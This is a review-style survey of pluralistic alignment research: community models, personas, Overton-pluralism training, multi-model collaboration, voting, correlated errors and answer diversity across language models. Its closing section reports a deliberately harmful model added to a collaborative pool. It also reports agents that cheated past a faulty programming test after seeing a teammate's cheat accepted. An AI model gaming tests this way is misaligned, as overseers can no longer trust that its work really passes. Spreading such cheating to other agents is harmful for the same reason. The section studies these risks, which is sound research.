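Asking the main model for diverse views beat Modular Pluralism in all eight cases. Shetty and colleagues write that the main models alone also beat it every time, and that the same holds for unaligned versions, but their figures contradict both claims. Aligned Llama 3 8B scored lower alone than with Modular Pluralism, as did the unaligned versions of Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT. Those two unaligned models still scored lower when asked for diverse views.

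The measure also favours long answers, because every extra sentence is another chance to match a value. ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average when asked for diverse views, but only 5.2 with Modular Pluralism. Per sentence, Modular Pluralism covered more values with six of the eight models. That comparison overstates its advantage, though, because a longer answer has fewer new values left to mention. Modular Pluralism had no clear lead when human judges compared answers to 100 of the questions either.

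A defender of Modular Pluralism could reply that the pool contained no health communities, which Shetty and colleagues concede. When they replaced the political community models with cultural ones, coverage rose only slightly (from 15.2% to 17.6% with Llama 2 7B), but models that had learned from patients, nurses or religious groups might have more to contribute on health than models of whole continents.

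Another measurement suggests that much of the loss happened when the main model summarized the community models' comments, so the pool of models was probably not the main problem. Together, the comments covered 47.8% of the listed values, more than any final answer in the table, while ChatGPT's answers covered only 18.1%. The gap is partly because several comments contain more text than one answer. If summarizing did cause much of the loss, adding health communities would help only if the main model also included more of their comments in its answers.

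### Personas instead of communities

EthosAgents needs no fine-tuning. For each question, DeepSeek-R1 generates six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian. Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-V3 write the personas' comments, and the main model combines them in the same three ways as in Modular Pluralism. EthosAgents is still a collaboration between several models, but no community has contributed to it.

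On the original Modular Pluralism tests, with Llama 2 13B as the main model, Zhong and colleagues report value coverage of 30.0% for EthosAgents and 22.2% for Modular Pluralism. But the 2024 paper had reported 29.4% for Modular Pluralism with aligned Llama 2 13B, so most of the gap may come from the rerun scoring lower than the original. Some of the gain could also come from using DeepSeek-V3, which generates much better text than Mistral-7B, rather than from using personas.

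On the health questions, Zhong and colleagues compare EthosAgents with the main model alone and with Modular Pluralism, but not with asking for diverse views. In the table, asking for diverse views scored higher than EthosAgents for four of the seven models they tested. EthosAgents did much better with the two Qwen models, and its 44.3% is the highest score in the table.

Personas can raise considerations that a single answer would miss. But as Wu and Bodhwani note, an invented persona is not equivalent to a real respondent, and generating many personas doesn't show how common their views are. Using personas also doesn't help underrepresented people take part in building the models, which is a goal of the position paper.

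### Pluralism from a single model

If one line of instruction does this well, training might do better. Ordinary alignment training may already help with Overton pluralism, even as it harms distributional pluralism. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found that aligned models write longer answers, which combine information that the unaligned model would spread over several answers.

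In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models directly for Overton pluralism by rewarding answers that covered more of the perspectives listed for a situation. They added a smaller reward for not repeating a perspective, because answers kept getting longer without it. On their own test, a trained Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights scored 46.7. Modular Pluralism, with the larger Qwen3-14B as its main model, and GPT-5.4, when asked for several perspectives, both scored 39.2.

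This test favours the trained model, because the test situations come from the same dataset as the training examples. That dataset also supplied the value lists for the 2024 tests of Modular Pluralism, and Shetty and colleagues also drew on it. A language model wrote the lists and people checked them. Fu and colleagues warn that the lists may lean towards the values of majority groups. If a value that matters to a small community is missing from the list, a community model gets no credit for raising it. All the coverage figures above may therefore understate what community models add.

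A better test would ask people whether an answer represents them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, where 1,208 participants, representative of the US population, rated eight models' answers to 60 questions. The researchers grouped participants by their ratings and scored each answer by the share of groups that felt well enough represented by it, according to the project's website. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, so on average a single model's answer did not represent most groups well enough. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that an automated version of the test ranks models much as people do, with a correlation of 0.88.

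Fu and colleagues ran an adjusted form of the automated version, and the order changed:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 0.441 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.428 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, asked for several perspectives | 0.394 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 0.359 |

On the new test, Modular Pluralism beat the small trained model that had previously outscored it. But it matched a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given only an instruction, and it trailed the best single models. Training carried over to this test, raising Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 with an instruction alone to 0.428.

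These scores come from the United States as a whole. Wu and Bodhwani looked for studies comparing models with real people's views and found none that measured how well answers cover the range of views within a subgroup. Members of a community also disagree with each other, and a pool with one model per community could hide those disagreements.

A single model also tends to adapt to whoever is asking. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A pool of models might do better, because an operator could hide the user's belief from the community models. The main model could still favour comments that agree with that belief, though.

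Steering can also work with one model. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set a target for each of several values, such as high for care and low for authority. The model reads a few scored examples and then scores each candidate answer on every value. The system picks the answer whose scores are closest to the targets. This needs no community models or retraining, but the system only chooses among the candidate answers, so it cannot offer a view that none of them contains.

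## Whether a group of models does better than one

Premise 3 is that a pool of models covers more than a single model does. Researchers have tested this by comparing a pool's answers with those of its best member, and by measuring how much the members differ. Most of these tests use questions with correct answers, so they show more about whether a pool covers a wider range of skills than about whether it represents a wider range of people.

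### Scores against the best single model

Feng and colleagues compared 24 of the 26 methods in the MoCo library on 11 datasets, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, safety, coding and instruction following. They used two pools, each with three small models. The models in the specialized pool had the same architecture but were fine-tuned on different data. The general-purpose pool had a Qwen, a Llama and an OLMo model. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for some of the methods.

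| Method | Level | Specialized pool | General-purpose pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | none | 0.549 | 0.582 |
| Model Swarms | weight | 0.729 | cannot run |
| LLM Blender (merges the best answers) | text | 0.550 | 0.694 |
| Routing by a prompted model | API | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Routing by a trained model | API | 0.552 | 0.539 |
| Debate | text | 0.473 | 0.541 |
| Knowledge Card | text | 0.471 | 0.534 |
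| Logit fusion (averages probabilities) | logit | 0.450 | cannot run |
| Multi-agent feedback | text | 0.415 | 0.475 |

Feng and colleagues report that collaboration beat the best single model in 61.0% of settings. In their results table, which groups the datasets into six areas, it did so in 132 of 234 comparisons, or 56%. Collaboration won half of the comparisons in the specialized pool and 66% in the general-purpose pool.

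The choice of method therefore matters a lot. Debate, feedback and Knowledge Card all averaged below the best single model in both pools. This is a bad sign for Modular Pluralism, which works much like Knowledge Card, although the tasks here are different.

A group's accuracy also depends on which models are in it. Feng and colleagues ran debates with five models, leaving out a different one each time. On school mathematics problems, accuracy ranged from 72.9% to 87.2% depending on which model was missing, so adding a model to a pool can evidently make the pool's answers worse.

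None of the 11 datasets tests pluralism. The library includes two datasets about cultures, BLEnD and CulturalBench, but Feng and colleagues left both out of the main comparison. The 61.0% is therefore evidence that collaboration can improve skills, but it doesn't measure whether a pool represents people better.

### How Model Swarms works

The best-scoring method searches for better weights. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Swarms*, treat each model as a point in a space where every weight is a coordinate. The models move through this space as follows:

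1. The system scores each model on about 200 example questions.
2. It gives each model a velocity, which is a direction in which to change its weights. At first this points towards another model, picked at random.
3. In each round, it updates every velocity, moves every model and scores them all again.
4. It stops after 50 rounds, or sooner if the best score stops improving, and keeps the best weights that any model reached.

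The update in step 3 is

v ← [a·v + b(p − x) + c(g − x) − d(w − x)] / (a + b + c + d)

x ← x + λv

Here x is the model's current weights and v is its velocity. The best weights this model has had so far are p, and the best and worst that any model has had are g and w. The numbers a, b, c and d combine fixed settings with random factors, and λ is the step length. Each model keeps some of its old direction while moving towards good weights and away from the worst ones.

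The team tested this method on two sets of questions about cultural norms. Accuracy rose from 54.4% for the best single model to 55.9% on one set, and from 58.5% to 60.3% on the other. These gains are much smaller than on reasoning tasks.

### Tuning and compute

The best single model is a weak baseline for a method like this, because nobody tunes it. The original experiments moved 20 models for up to 50 rounds and scored each model on 200 questions per round, which takes up to 200,000 answers. Choosing the best of the ten starting models takes only 2,000. Several of the strongest methods in MoCo also use example questions to train models or search for weights, while the best single model is left unchanged. A fairer comparison would fine-tune one model on the same examples.

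One of the original experiments came close to this. It used DPO, a common way of fine-tuning a model on preferences, with the same 200 instructions and the same reward models (programs that score answers).

| What the reward model prefers | Best single model | DPO | Model Swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally good answers | 0.562 | 0.617 | 0.621 |
| Long answers | 0.642 | 0.682 | 0.770 |
| Short answers | 0.490 | 0.599 | 0.639 |

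Model Swarms still came first, but it lost most of its lead in general answer quality. It did better at following opposite preferences, which is a simple form of steerability, though a preference for long answers is very different from a moral outlook.

Scoring also accounts for part of the lead in MoCo. About half of Model Swarms' advantage over the best single model comes from instruction following, where a reward model judges the answers. The search optimizes scores on example questions, so it presumably learned to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. Without instruction following, Model Swarms is still clearly ahead, with an average of 0.693 compared with 0.584 for the best single model.

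Feng and colleagues also report that groups solved, on average, 18.5% of the problems that no member had solved alone. They call this "collaborative emergence" and describe the problems as "impossible" for the individual models, but a model that fails once may succeed on another try. If three models each get a question right in 30% of attempts, independently of one another, all three will fail 34% of the time. The question would then count as impossible, although each model would still have a 30% chance of getting it right on another attempt. Feng and colleagues do not report a comparison with repeated attempts by one model.

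On general knowledge, the groups solved 15.8% of the "impossible" questions. This isn't evidence of a new skill, because these datasets are mostly multiple choice and a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. In coding, the groups solved 17.6% of the "impossible" problems, which guessing cannot explain. But the coding test has only 114 problems, and the best single model solved 55% of them, so at most 51 were "impossible".

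*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that splitting one model's token budget into several separate attempts brought substantial gains on a set of very hard academic questions and on a health benchmark, provided that each attempt had enough tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a user would still need a way to pick the right answer.

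### Debate and voting

Debate looks weaker against a stronger baseline. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared five debate methods with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells one model to think step by step. They used four models and nine benchmarks. No debate method beat chain-of-thought prompting in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The original method by Du and colleagues won 13.9%, tied 44.4% and lost 41.7%.

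With GPT-4o mini on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, direct answers were right 65.3% of the time. Debate raised this to 74.7%, but two simpler methods did better. Chain-of-thought reached 80.7%, and taking the most common of several chain-of-thought answers from the same model reached 82.1%.

Later evidence supports this. *PACE* (2026) pools studies that compare a single model with systems in which several agents work together. Letting the single model make repeated attempts instead of one lowered the systems' relative performance by 3.6 percentage points on average, and lowered it in 64 of 72 cases. In the two studies that gave the single model an equal budget, the multi-agent systems did slightly worse on average.

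Most debate research, however, uses copies of one model. Zhang and colleagues found that all five methods improved when the debaters used different models. This supports the position paper's emphasis on diversity, but it doesn't show that a mixed group beats its strongest member, which is a harder test.

Voting is the simplest way to run that test. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models answered 88.0% of medical questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for the best single model, and cost ten times as much. The best committee, chosen after seeing the results, reached only 89.4%. *BioEVAL* (2026) found a somewhat larger gain in bioengineering, where the best five-model committee scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%. That committee included a model with only 0.8 billion weights, so a weak model can help if it makes different mistakes. But this committee was also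 chosen after seeing the results, and it led by only about nine questions.

There is a limit to what such methods can achieve. When a system routes, cascades or votes, its final answer is always one that some member gave. As *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) explains, this means that

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. In a pool of 67 models, on tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat the best one unless a router had good information about which model to trust. Adding models helped only if they failed on different questions.

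The gap between this limit and actual performance can be large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was correct on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5% and a majority vote on only 84.3%. Some of the 98.4% must be luck, since one of fifteen models will often guess right. The example still shows why premises 3 and 4 are separate, because the models together covered more questions than the best one, but the majority vote lost that advantage.

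### Shared mistakes

Voting failed in the Colombian test because the models made the same mistakes. When several were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among 71 models on a general knowledge test. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options.

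Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this trend continues, a pool of leading commercial models will become less varied as the models improve.

When models make similar judgements, a job applicant rejected by one may be rejected by others too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared bias may not explain the whole difference.

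Forecasts show how little an additional model can add. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If n forecasts have errors of equal size and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.77, the result is 1.2, so the second and third models together add about a fifth of an independent forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, forecasts from three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasts. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research with different questions, and because surprising events push everyone's errors in the same direction.

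### Whether different models write different answers

Questions of value often have no correct answer, so researchers also compare what models write when many answers would be acceptable. In a related test in MoCo, Feng and colleagues measured how performance changed with the number of different models in a pool of eight. They tested one model repeated eight times, then pools with two, four and eight different models. Performance rose with diversity, but a pool of eight different models is also more likely to contain a good one, which could account for some of the rise.

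A similar test of Model Swarms has a more basic problem. Feng and colleagues found that ten different starting models did 35.3% better than one model repeated ten times. But in the formula above, the differences between identical models are all zero, and so is their initial velocity, so the ten copies never move and the search returns the model it started with. The 35.3% therefore measures what searching adds and doesn't isolate the value of diversity.

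Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared the answers themselves. This team shares members with that of the position paper, and its results are awkward for the case for collaboration. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured the cosine similarity of pairs of embeddings a and b:

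similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if the models share training data and methods.

These numbers are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that the team found for randomly paired answers, but random pairs mostly answer different requests and so have little reason to be similar. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same request that express different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range between models. Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as a reference for the scale and "not a matched baseline".

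A smaller effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61.2% in *Artificial Hivemind*. However, the 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is good evidence that models repeat themselves but much weaker evidence that different models agree.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Other answers compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither team measured how often people do so when given the same request.

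Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared models with people by giving 23 open models 390 prompts in 13 languages, each already answered by about three volunteers. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. By this measure, switching models closes about half of the gap between the variety in one model's answers and the variety in people's.

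This is the best support in the dispute for premise 3, and it also shows the limits of a pool of general-purpose models. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', and the researchers checked other similarity measures only for answers from the same model. Some of the smallest models also looked diverse because they wrote gibberish in languages other than English. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than the models'. Across languages, models that translated better into a language tended to show less variety in it, relative to people. Like the finding on shared mistakes, this suggests that better general-purpose models may not be more varied.

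None of these measures detects values directly. Essays for and against a smoking ban could receive a high similarity score because they use nearly the same words, while two essays in favour could score low because they use different examples. Shared mistakes don't show shared values either, because models could agree on a wrong date and still disagree about euthanasia. Chandak and colleagues tested values more directly by giving twelve models clinical dilemmas, and the models differed in their priorities. For other values and other communities, researchers would need to compare the positions that models take and check them against what people in those communities think.

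### Risks of an open pool

A pool that accepts models from anyone may also accept harmful ones. In *Among Us*, a study that Feng also worked on, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one deliberately harmful model to a pool of five. This lowered performance by about 7% on reasoning and 8% on safety. Using an outside model to disable the worst-scoring members restored about 95% of the original performance, but this filter might also remove a community model whose answers are merely unusual.

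Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases.
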